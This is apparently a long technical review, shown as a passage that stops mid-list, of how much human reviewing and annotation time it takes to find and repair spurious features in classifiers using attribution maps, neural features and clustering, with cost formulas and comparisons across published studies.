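# How Much Human Effort It Takes to Find and Fix Spurious Features with Explanations

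## The debugging loop and how its human cost is counted

In explanation-driven debugging, people look at explanations of a trained machine-learning model's decisions, meaning any output that shows what a decision is based on, and point out cues that have nothing to do with the task. Developers then change the model or its training data so that it stops relying on those cues. This is needed because a model can do well on test data for reasons that will fail elsewhere, and people can't detect this from the accuracy figure alone. Researchers have counted the human time involved in several units that don't convert easily into one another.

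If most waterbirds in a set of training photographs have water behind them and most landbirds have land, a classifier can tell nearly all of them apart from the background alone. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, took a model with this fault through the full debugging loop. They trained a standard image network (ResNet50) on 4,795 such pictures and computed an attribution map for each one, which marks how much each part of the picture contributed to the model's decision. If the map highlights the lake and not the duck, the model relied on the background. Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each map and answered a single question, whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. The researchers did not use maps on which the workers disagreed. They then trained the model for ten more passes, pulling its attribution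 maps towards the approved highlights and away from the rejected ones. Finally, they measured accuracy separately for waterbirds and landbirds on each kind of background. Accuracy in the worst of these four combinations rose from about 28% to about 72%.

The debugging loop has six steps: train, explain, review, annotate, repair and check. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies on text models, groups them into three: show explanations, collect feedback and update the model. Developers can run the loop once or many times. In an early example from the survey, from 2016, crowd workers looked at word-importance scores for ten newsgroup posts and picked out words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They repeated the whole process for three rounds,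 and the model generalised better after each.

A review is one look by a person at one explanation, and an annotation is the feedback the person records for the repair, such as a mask, a yes or no, a label or a sentence. Lee and colleagues' workers did both with one click, but the two are worth counting separately because someone searching for an unknown fault may look through hundreds of explanations and record nothing about most of them.

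### Spurious features, groups and datasets

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, like the water behind a duck. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes such features by origin. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world, because waterbirds spend more time near water. A photographer's signature that appeared only on the waterbird pictures would be an artefact of how the data was collected.

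The same survey notes that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, which is why the loop needs a person. If the developers had wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's shape the spurious one, even if the pictures and labels were identical. Ordinary training, which minimises average loss with no correction for spurious features, has no information about which cue the developers intended, and it tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn.

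The standard test bed for the bird problem is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest, with 95% of each class on the matching background. A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four, with these numbers of training pictures:

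| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that ignored the bird would get 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%, and the other 240 wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

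However, the baseline can be much lower than that 60.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, and with a strong penalty on large weights it was 21.3%. Lee and colleagues started from 28.35% with the same architecture. So a gain of 40 points in one paper and 15 in another may reflect different starting points more than different repairs.

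A second common task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to train a model to tell blond from dark hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, and with ordinary training Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group. Lee and colleagues' figures aren't comparable because their CelebA task was to detect a smile, with hair colour as the spurious feature. A third task uses skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) to tell malignant from benign lesions. Coloured plasters, an artefact of the clinic rather than a sign of health, lie beside many of the benign lesions and hardly any of the malignant ones.

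Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which state whether each example contains the spurious feature. In Waterbirds these labels take no extra work, because the dataset's makers chose every background. For skin photographs, somebody has to check each image for plasters. A developer could also use the same labels to repair the model directly.

### What people look at

An attribution map covers one input, so a person who wants to check the whole training set has to review one map per image. Other explanations describe the network itself. A neural feature is a single unit or direction inside the network, which people interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a smile classifier, Lee and colleagues found one unit that responded to smiling mouths and another that responded to blond hair, and they represented each unit by the three image patches that activated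 it most. The number of units depends on the architecture and does not grow with the dataset. The layer they examined has 2,048 units.

To find a concept direction, the developers start with a concept that someone has already named. They collect photographs with and without plasters, and fit a direction in a layer's activations that separates the two sets. The position of a new photograph's activations along that direction indicates how strongly the network represents the plaster. Most of the human work is noticing the plasters and gathering the examples, which happens before the explanation exists.

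Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a trade-off between explaining single predictions and explaining the model as a whole. Reviewing predictions one at a time takes a lot of effort, but an overview of the model can hide a fault that affects few examples. A method with fewer items to review therefore does not necessarily take less effort to find a given fault.

### A cost model

Human time over a whole debugging effort is the time spent on reviews, annotations and checks, added up over the rounds:

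$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left( n^{\text{rev}}_r\, t^{\text{rev}} + n^{\text{ann}}_r\, t^{\text{ann}} + n^{\text{chk}}_r\, t^{\text{chk}} \right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of rounds, each $n$ is a count of items in round $r$, and each $t$ is the number of seconds a person spends on one item. When a person looks and answers in a single act, as with a yes or no on a map, the time counts once. When several people look at the same item, each look counts separately. Lee and colleagues had two workers annotate each of their 4,795 bird pictures, for a total of 9,590 judgements.

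The formula leaves out machine time, which can be small. Repairing the bird classifier, for example, took 288 seconds on one graphics processor. The formula also leaves out the developers' hours. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish the people who give feedback from the developers who train the model and organise the work. One person may fill both roles, but a hospital's developers would need a doctor to give the feedback.

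Checking is the easiest part of the human effort to forget, and timings from a neighbouring field suggest that it can take a large share of the time. In *Memento No More* (2025), experts coached AI agents by reading failed attempts and writing hints. Each finished hint took an estimated 19 minutes. Finding the mistake took five of those minutes, and verifying that the feedback picked out the right steps and corrected them took at least seven and a half, more than the writing did. The 24 hints for one benchmark took 7.6 hours in total, and a study that timed only the writing would have missed most of that time. The proportions may well differ for masks on photographs.

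The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. In an invented example, three teams repair the same skin classifier, which was trained on 5,000 photographs. Each team needs one round, and all three succeed equally. Team A's crowd workers draw masks over plasters, Team B's crowd workers answer yes or no about attribution maps, and Team C's dermatologist judges neural features.

| | Team A: masks | Team B: yes or no | Team C: features |
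|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 100 × 3 s | 1,200 × 3 s | 240 × 10 s |
| Annotations | 100 × 60 s | 1,200 × 1 s | 240 × 1 s |
| Checks | 60 × 5 s | 60 × 5 s | 60 × 5 s |
| Share of photographs annotated | 2% | 24% | 0% |
| Total time | 110 min | 85 min | 49 min |
| Expert time | 0 min | 0 min | 49 min |

C requires annotating the smallest share of the data, and B the largest. A needs the fewest annotations, at 100, but takes the most minutes, while C takes the fewest. However, C uses the most expert time, and if the dermatologist's hour costs more than about two and a quarter times a crowd worker's, C also costs the most money.

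Published figures also vary in which of these units they use. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports effort as the share of images given bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the object. Boxes on only 1% of images improved the placement of attribution maps, and boxes on 10% worked about as well as boxes on all of them. These percentages help a reader whose dataset is of similar size, but 1% of a million images would still mean drawing 10,000 boxes.

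*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) measures annotation cost in money, using crd-worker prices of 1.2 cents for an image label and 3.6 cents for a bounding box. Explanations cut the number of training images needed by at least a factor of three, and by as much as ten for very small training sets, so the paper concludes that buying them is more efficient. The advantage looks smaller once labels are counted, because each image needs a label as well as a box. Unless the box price already includes the label, an explained image costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a labelled one. At that price, explanations would lose money if they cut the number of images threefold, though the saving would still be substantial with a tenfold cut.

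*ER-Test* (2022) probably has the fairest design of the three. It compares labels with rationales (words that a person marks as the reason for a label) under equal time budgets. The researchers timed crowd workers on a sample of 200 texts and used the averages to estimate how large a training set each kind of annotation would yield in a given time. The longer budgets are extrapolations, so they don't account for workers getting faster with practice or getting tired.

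### How often studies report the cost

Equal-time comparisons were rare when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed the field in 2021. Only some of the 15 studies they reviewed discussed efficiency, and those mainly covered either generating explanations or the time people spent giving feedback. None considered all three steps of the survey's debugging loop together.

Three of the studies that the survey cites for efficiency plotted the model's improvement against the number of explanations computed, which measures machine work. The survey classes all three as simulations, which used known answers in place of people. Of the two studies it cites for human time, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave people the same amount of time for debugging as for labelling and compared the resulting accuracy. Yao and colleagues (2021) fixed the improvement and compared the time people needed to reach it. The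 two sets of results cannot be compared directly without further assumptions.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that most evaluations ignored how fast a person can detect a fault, because they showed people only examples that contained it. In their demonstration, a sentiment classifier had learned to treat the word "movie" as a sign of a positive review, yet the word occurred in fewer than 3.3% of the examples. A person opening explanations at random would have to view more than 30, on average, to see the word once. Experiments that start with such an example leave this search out of their review counts.

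Later surveys don't record much change. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) noted that explanations demand extra work from annotators and found a lack of studies comparing types of explanation. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) wrote that to their knowledge nobody had explored how to request explanation feedback only when it is worth the effort, and that many recent studies simulated their users. In December 2024, *Navigating Shortcuts* still listed the efficient use of human effort as a key research direction, since people are often reluctant to label or validate many samples. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, an October 2026 review of the related task of correcting image segmentations, still had to argue that authors should specify their units of effort and the actions available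 to the annotator.

Individual papers have done more to measure human effort than the surveys suggest. *ER-Test* uses time budgets for annotation, and *Machine Learning from Explanations* gives prices for it, but both leave out the search for the spurious feature that comes first. *Memento No More* gives times in minutes for finding the fault, writing the feedback and checking it, but the faults were agents' mistakes in office and question-answering tasks, not spurious features.

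## How many explanations a person must look through to find a spurious feature

The simplest way to look for a spurious feature that nobody has named yet is to open explanations at random. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the explanations shows the feature, and a person who has it in front of them recognises it as a fault with probability $d$. Each review then succeeds with probability $pd$, and the chance of finding the feature at least once in $n$ reviews is

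$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

To have a chance $P$ of finding the feature, a person must review $\ln(1-P)/\ln(1-pd)$ explanations, rounded up, where $p$ is the share of explanations that show the feature and $d$ is the chance that the person recognises it when it is shown. If 1% of explanations show the feature and the person always recognises it, a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 reviews. If the person recognises it only half the time, it takes 598. When $pd$ is small, a 95% chance takes close to $3/(pd)$ reviews, so halving either $p$ or $d$ roughly doubles the number. The average search takes only $1/(pd)$ reviews, which is 100 in the first example, but a person who stopped after 100 would miss the feature 37% of the time. Finding the word "movie" in Idahl and colleagues' sentiment classifier takes 30 reviews on average, but at least 90 for a 95% chance.

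The value of $p$ depends on where the person looks. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found that several classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, label a picture of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". The feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, so a person opening those pictures at random would need 19 reviews for a 95% chance of finding it at $d = 1$, and 39 at $d = 0.5$. Someone with no reason to suspect the hummingbird class would have to do the same for every class, which takes 19,000 reviews at $d = 1$, or about 26 hours at five seconds each. For features that appear in only 1% of a class's pictures, the total rises to 299,000 reviews and over 400 hours.

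The formula also assumes that each look is an independent chance to recognise the feature, which is optimistic. A value of $d = 0.5$ could mean that everyone recognises the feature half the time, or that half of all people always recognise it and the other half never do. In the second case, a single reviewer's chance of success stays at or below 50% however many explanations they open, so adding another reviewer helps more than having the same one continue. Neuhaus and colleagues say earlier tests of attribution maps for this job had mixed success, so it would be unwise to assume that $d$ is close to 1.

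For the same reason, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no spurious feature. After 299 clean reviews, a person can be fairly confident that $pd$ is below 1%, but can't tell whether the feature is rare or hard to recognise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly argues that heatmaps for individual predictions can't show that a model consistently avoids spurious strategies.

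Researchers have shortened the search by grouping similar attribution maps so that a person can review a few from each group, or by having people review the network's neural features.

### Clustering attribution maps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups attribution maps that look alike. It comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The analyst first computes a map for every example of interest with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the model's output score back through the network until each pixel has a share of it. After shrinking the maps to a common size, the analyst builds a graph in which each map is a point and the weight of the line between two maps is their similarity. With the similarities in a matrix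 $W$ and its row sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, spectral clustering takes the eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

that belong to the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each map a short list of coordinates, and similar maps end up close together. Each well-separated group contributes an eigenvalue near zero, so a jump after the fifth eigenvalue, for example, suggests five groups. A person then opens some maps from each group and decides whether the model's behaviour there is legitimate.

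Clustering could reduce the number of maps a person must view, as a hypothetical example shows. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so a feature in 1% of them appears in 13. A person viewing maps from the class at random, without repeats, would need to view about 270 for a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once, compared with 299 if images could repeat. If all 13 maps landed in one of ten clusters, a person who opened five maps per cluster would need to view at most 50. Seeing five similar maps side by side might also make the feature easier to recognise.

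The saving depends on those 13 maps falling in the same cluster and on the number of clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. With too few, the 13 maps are hidden in a larger group, and with too many, the person must again open hundreds of maps. The choice of spectral clustering is also somewhat arbitrary, since the 2026 reproducibility study found no explicit reason in the original paper for preferring it to other techniques.

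*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans and reduced each cluster to a single picture, its mean heatmap. This leaves about as little to review as possible, but an average would blur any cue that changes position from scan to scan.

The clustering also works poorly for cues that change position from picture to picture. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on skin photographs from the ISIC collection, many of which contain real artefacts such as rulers. They also added an artificial one, a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma pictures. When they clustered the input maps of the melanoma pictures, those with the black circle formed their own group, while those with rulers were scattered across the whole plot. SpRAy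 on input maps compares relevance position by position, so it works for a cue that stays in one place, but rulers can lie anywhere in the frame.

The same pictures did form clusters, one of rulers and another of black circles, when the researchers used relevance scores from a hidden layer. They took the scores after the third of the network's four main blocks and kept only each channel's highest score across all positions. A channel that responds to ruler markings then gets a high score wherever the ruler is in the picture.

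Pahde and colleagues also clustered the channels themselves, grouping those that the model uses on the same pictures. The channels that stood apart included some for rulers and some for a bluish tint. A person then reviews only these few channels.

However, a reviewer using any of these plots may be inclined to open the outliers first, and a spurious feature can be too common to appear as an outlier. Pahde and colleagues inserted a burst of static noise into half of the heart recordings for one condition, a thickening of the heart muscle. SpRAy grouped the altered recordings into a coherent cluster, but the cluster did not stand apart from the others. The researchers suggest that the high share of altered recordings had made reliance on the noise a dominant behaviour. The same would probably happen with a test set in the reproducibility study, in which half of the pictures of the digit zero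 are red, so neither colour is the exception.

Frequency may not be the only cause, because Pahde and colleagues report similar trouble with a timestamp that they added to only 10% of the diseased examples in a set of gut images. Presumably the model relied heavily on the timestamp wherever it occurred. Their remedy is to look at the model's typical behaviour as well as its odd behaviour, which gives the person more to review. They used a method that sorts a class's examples into a few prediction strategies and shows a prototype of each, and one prototype for the heart condition showed the model relying on the static noise.

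Even a true outlier may be harmless. Pahde and colleagues note that unusual model behaviour can be clinically valid but rare, so a domain expert often has to judge it. They also analysed one class at a time, because clusters drawn from several classes may just reproduce the classes. The expert therefore has to repeat the review for each class.

These experiments show which artefacts form a visible cluster, and every artefact the researchers considered turned up with at least one of the methods. They are weaker evidence of how much reviewing the clusters save, because the researchers had inserted several of the artefacts themselves and knew what to look for. The inserted artefacts were also common, appearing in 10% to 50% of the affected class, so random review within the class would have found them in 5 to 29 looks if the person always recognised them. Clustering helps more when a feature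 is rare or hard to recognise in a single picture.

### Reviewing neural features through their top images

Clustering examples starts from one map per example, whereas Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient Imagenet*, had people judge individual units of the network, each shown through the five images that activate it most. If a unit responds to bird feeders, all five images will probably contain one, even if feeders are rare in the class. In the search formula, $p$ is then close to 1 for anyone who inspects that unit, and the hard part is choosing which units to inspect.

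The layer they used has 2,048 units, and a unit can be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to flowers, which are part of a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly. People therefore have to judge a unit separately for each class, so the number of possible reviews grows with the number of classes and reaches about two million for ImageNet.

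Singla and Feizi narrowed the choice automatically. For class $i$ and unit $j$ they computed

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \bar{r}_{ij}\, w_{ij}$$

where $\bar{r}_{ij}$ is the unit's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight with which the unit feeds into the class's score. They kept the five most important units per class. To save money they covered only 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs to review. The network had gone through adversarial training, meaning that it had learned to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise.

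For each pair, Mechanical Turk workers saw the five images, a heatmap for each, and a version of each image altered to amplify whatever the unit responds to. A second panel described the class. The workers said whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog is still recognisable without them. The final version instead asked whether the feature was part of the object.

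The majority placed the focus outside the main object for 160 of the 1,160 pairs, spread over 93 classes. That is one spurious feature for every 7.3 pairs reviewed. Singla and Feizi had picked the 232 classes on which two networks did best and worst, so the sample was not random. But the rate was similar when Moayeri and colleagues applied the same procedure to the other 768 classes. They found 468 spurious features in 3,840 pairs, or one in 8.2. For all of ImageNet they report 630 in 5,000 pairs, or one in 7.9, although the two separate counts add up to 628.

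Each of these reviews took several people. Singla and Feizi state that five workers judged every pair, but they also report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, which makes 1,160 judgements, or one per pair. The average is probably a mistake, because the paper quotes five workers' reasons for each of two sample pairs. In the later study, 137 workers completed an average of 140.15 tasks each, which makes about 19,200 judgements for 3,840 pairs, or about five per pair.

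Workers in both studies got 10 cents a task and earned about $8 an hour on average, so each judgement took roughly 45 seconds. Five judgements on each of 7.9 pairs take 30 minutes of crowd time, or about $4, for each spurious feature found. With one judge per pair, it would take six minutes. A simpler task might reduce this further. In the reasons they typed for Singla and Feizi, workers used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the altered images, only 29 times. They had been instructed to use the altered images only when the heatmaps were unclear.

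Finding any spurious feature at all is quick with this kind of search. Moayeri and colleagues found at least one in 357 of the 1,000 classes, so a person who picked classes at random would have a 95% chance of success after seven classes, or 35 pairs. But a person looking for a particular feature won't find it, however careful they are, if it isn't among the five units shown for its class. With random review, more looking always raises the chance of finding the feature, as long as the person can recognise it. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth places in the importance ranking than higher up, and suggest that a thorough search may need to go beyond five.

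On a smaller dataset, a person can review more units per class. Moayeri and colleagues used UTKFace, a set of face photographs, to train only a new final layer on top of the existing adversarially trained network, which takes minutes. They then inspected the 15 most important units for each of the two gender classes and five race classes, for a total of 105 reviews. They found at least one spurious feature in every class, such as a suit and tie for men.

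#### From five images to the rest of the class

Finding the feature in five images also produces a longer list of images that contain it. Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most, which is 5% of a typical class, and showed five new workers the top five next to the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95%, most of the workers said that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. Moayeri and colleagues extended the test to the top 260 images and required four of the five workers to agree. Of all 5,000 pairs, 95.3% passed. Both tests sampled only a few images from each list, so they support the lists as a whole but don't show that every image contains the feature. Neither test measured how many images with the feature are missing from the lists.

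Many of the features that people judged spurious had little effect on predictions. Singla and Feizi added a small amount of noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much a standard network's accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by less than 5. But only 34 of the 93 classes had a spurious feature for which noise reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than it did for some legitimate feature. A developer who cares only about spurious features with a large effect can expect to review well over eight pairs to find each one.

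Moayeri and colleagues used the labelled units to sort each class's images by how strongly the spurious features appear in them. They then tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the spurious features were absent. The size of the drop varied far more between classes than between models, and the drops in each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that people can search one network for spurious features and apply the results to others trained on the same data. To repair five of the models, the researchers retrained the final layer of each on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each affected class. This cut the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

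### Reviewing principal components

The bird feeder is missing from these results for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to how the units were chosen. Ranking units by average contribution favours those that respond to what most hummingbird pictures have in common, so the top five units show similar pictures.

They therefore looked for variation within each class. For class $k$ they multiplied the activations of the last hidden layer by the class's weights to get a vector $\psi_k(x)$ for each image $x$, and ran a principal component analysis on these vectors over the class's training images. Each component is a direction $v_l$ that combines many units. Its contribution to the class's score is

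$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l \rangle \, \langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k, v_l \rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The contributions of all components add up to the score, apart from a constant. Because the components are at right angles to each other, they tend to pick out different subgroups of the class, and the second component for hummingbirds picked out the feeders.

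Software then selected what the person would see. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, it altered a plain grey image to raise the component's contribution. The researchers kept the ten components per class whose altered images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger that classification. Neuhaus and colleagues call such spurious features harmful and searched only for them.

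One machine-learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, spending about 45 seconds on the ten components of each class. The reviewer marked a component only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the top five training images all contained that thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the class object. This produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 230 classes.

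| | Singla and Feizi | Moayeri and colleagues, new classes | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 768 | 1,000 |
| Items reviewed | 1,160 | 3,840 | 10,000 |
| Spurious features found | 160 | 468 | 322 |
| Items per feature found | 7.3 | 8.2 | 31 |
| People per item | 5 | 5 | 1, plus a check of marked items |
| Time per judgement | 45 s | 45 s | 4.5 s |
| Time per feature found | 27 min | 31 min | 2.4 min, without the check |

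Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer looked through about four times as many items per feature found, yet spent less than a tenth of the time. Much of the time difference comes from how the studies organised the work. An expert clicking through ten components on a familiar screen is faster than a crowd worker who has to read a class description and type a reason, and using one person instead of five cuts the labour to a fifth. Relying on a single reviewer is also a weakness, because the second person looked only at components the first had marked and so could not catch anything the first had missed.

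The low yield per item is partly due to the stricter criterion. Neuhaus and colleagues say their results are difficult to compare with the earlier ones because the networks and the number of items per class also differed. When they computed their top five components on Singla and Feizi's network, they found more varied subgroups than with the top five units and, under the weaker criterion, more spurious features.

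Their proposed repair, SpuFix, needs no further labels and no retraining. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class's score whenever that contribution is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of components that the reviewers marked as spurious for class $k$. For any other ImageNet classifier, the software finds the direction in that network that best matches $\alpha_l$ over the training images, and truncates it in the same way. The 13 hours of reviewing can therefore be reused for other ImageNet classifiers without reviewing each one.

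To test the repair, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the class object. They measured how well a model's confidence separates these photographs from real pictures of the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SpuFix raised the average for the network they had reviewed from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Stronger models gained less, with one rising from 0.882 to 0.907 and another from 0.921 to 0.927, both with no loss of accuracy. Building the test took more looks than the search because two people had to agree on each of the 7,500 photographs, which required at least 15,000 looks, not counting rejected photographs.

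Principal components probably miss some cues too, namely those that appear in nearly every picture of a class. Such a cue hardly varies, so most of it would end up in the class average, which the method subtracts. Singla and Feizi's ranking by average contribution is better suited to these cues, so a developer with enough time would have reason to use both lists.

Some cues are hard to find by looking at top images, whichever list the person uses. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, as Pahde and colleagues point out, and its five top images may show only one. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues without a location in the image, such as a person's gender, because a heatmap can't highlight them. Pahde and colleagues had this problem when they brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The brightness was not clearly visible when they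 mapped the network's channels, but they easily detected it by clustering the X-rays' attribution maps.

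## How reliably people recognise a spurious feature in an explanation

In the search formula, $d$ is the chance that a person recognises a spurious feature on seeing it, and it has to be estimated from user studies. Some researchers ask people what the model relies on, and others ask whether they would recommend the model. The two measures can disagree, because a person may notice a fault but not think it serious enough to reject the model.

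### The husky-and-wolf study

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, reports the best-known success. LIME explains a single prediction by removing parts of the input at random, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. For a photograph, it shows the patches that contribute most to the predicted class.

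The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

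| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The share of students who named the snow rose from 44% to 93% after they saw explanations, although with only 27 students the true figure after explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. Two students still didn't name the snow but three still trusted the model, so at least one student named the snow and trusted the model anyway.

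This task was easier than a real search because both errors pointed to the snow, which probably appeared in half of the pictures. The 93% is also the chance of recognition after ten explanations, so the chance per review may be lower. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the pictures a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the newsgroup experiment described earlier, in which crowd workers deleted irrelevant words over three rounds. The workers had no machine-learning background, and nobody told them which words were at fault. They took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, or about 22 seconds for each explanation of ten words. They largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the 200 words selected on average, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68. The model relied on the word "Posting", for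 example, which comes from the message headers and has no connection to whether a post is Christian or atheist, so a person can recognise it as spurious without any expertise.

### Whether people use the maps or the predictions

People can also judge a model by its errors, without using the explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They looked at photographs of four breeds at a time, with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

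One of the five models was sound. Another had learned from randomly assigned labels, a third had lost the trained weights of its last layer, and a fourth had to classify breeds it had never seen. The fifth relied on a spurious feature, because the researchers had given each breed its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. These were the average ratings for the sound model and the one with spurious backgrounds, for three ways of computing the maps:

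| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, participants rated the faulty model at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Whether a review helps can therefore depend on the kind of map used. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so it can't show how much the better maps helped compared with predictions alone.

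For each kind of map, most participants said that the spurious model's map did not highlight what they expected. They still rejected this model less firmly than the other three defective ones. They judged those three mainly by the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong. The spurious model's test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its predictions presumably looked right and only the maps revealed the fault. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions when they can't judge the answer themselves.

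The researchers also tested by computer which defects the maps exposed. The maps marked a spurious background as important, but they were poor at revealing wrong labels. When the researchers trained one model with the correct label for a picture and another with the wrong one, the two maps of that picture looked alike. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps after the network lost the weights of its upper layers. So the maps were most informative about the spurious background, but participants were least willing to reject models with that defect.

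Other studies have found a similar pattern. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found that in tasks where people had to judge the AI system, the maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people pay more attention to an explanation when it surprises them. Both findings are a problem for debugging, because a spurious feature mostly leads to correct predictions on data like the training set, which give people little reason to study the map.

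### When nobody has named the feature

In practice, a person searching for a spurious feature may not know which one to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to the training pictures of a single class. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds.

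To confirm that a model relied on a feature, the researchers added the feature to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on it if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class that had the feature in training. A sound model had to switch less than 10% of its predictions for every feature.

They tested three types of explanation:

- **Attribution maps**, computed in four ways. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the spurious feature, on a scale where 1 means identical, above 0.75 counts as high similarity, and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. For models that relied on the tag, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88. For the blur, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps hardly showed it even to someone who knew about it.
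- **Concept directions**, used to measure how strongly a class's score responds to a concept. They revealed the tag and the stripes if somebody had collected examples of them first, but not the blur. Scores for other concepts, such as the wrist in a hand X-ray, gave no sign that anything was wrong.
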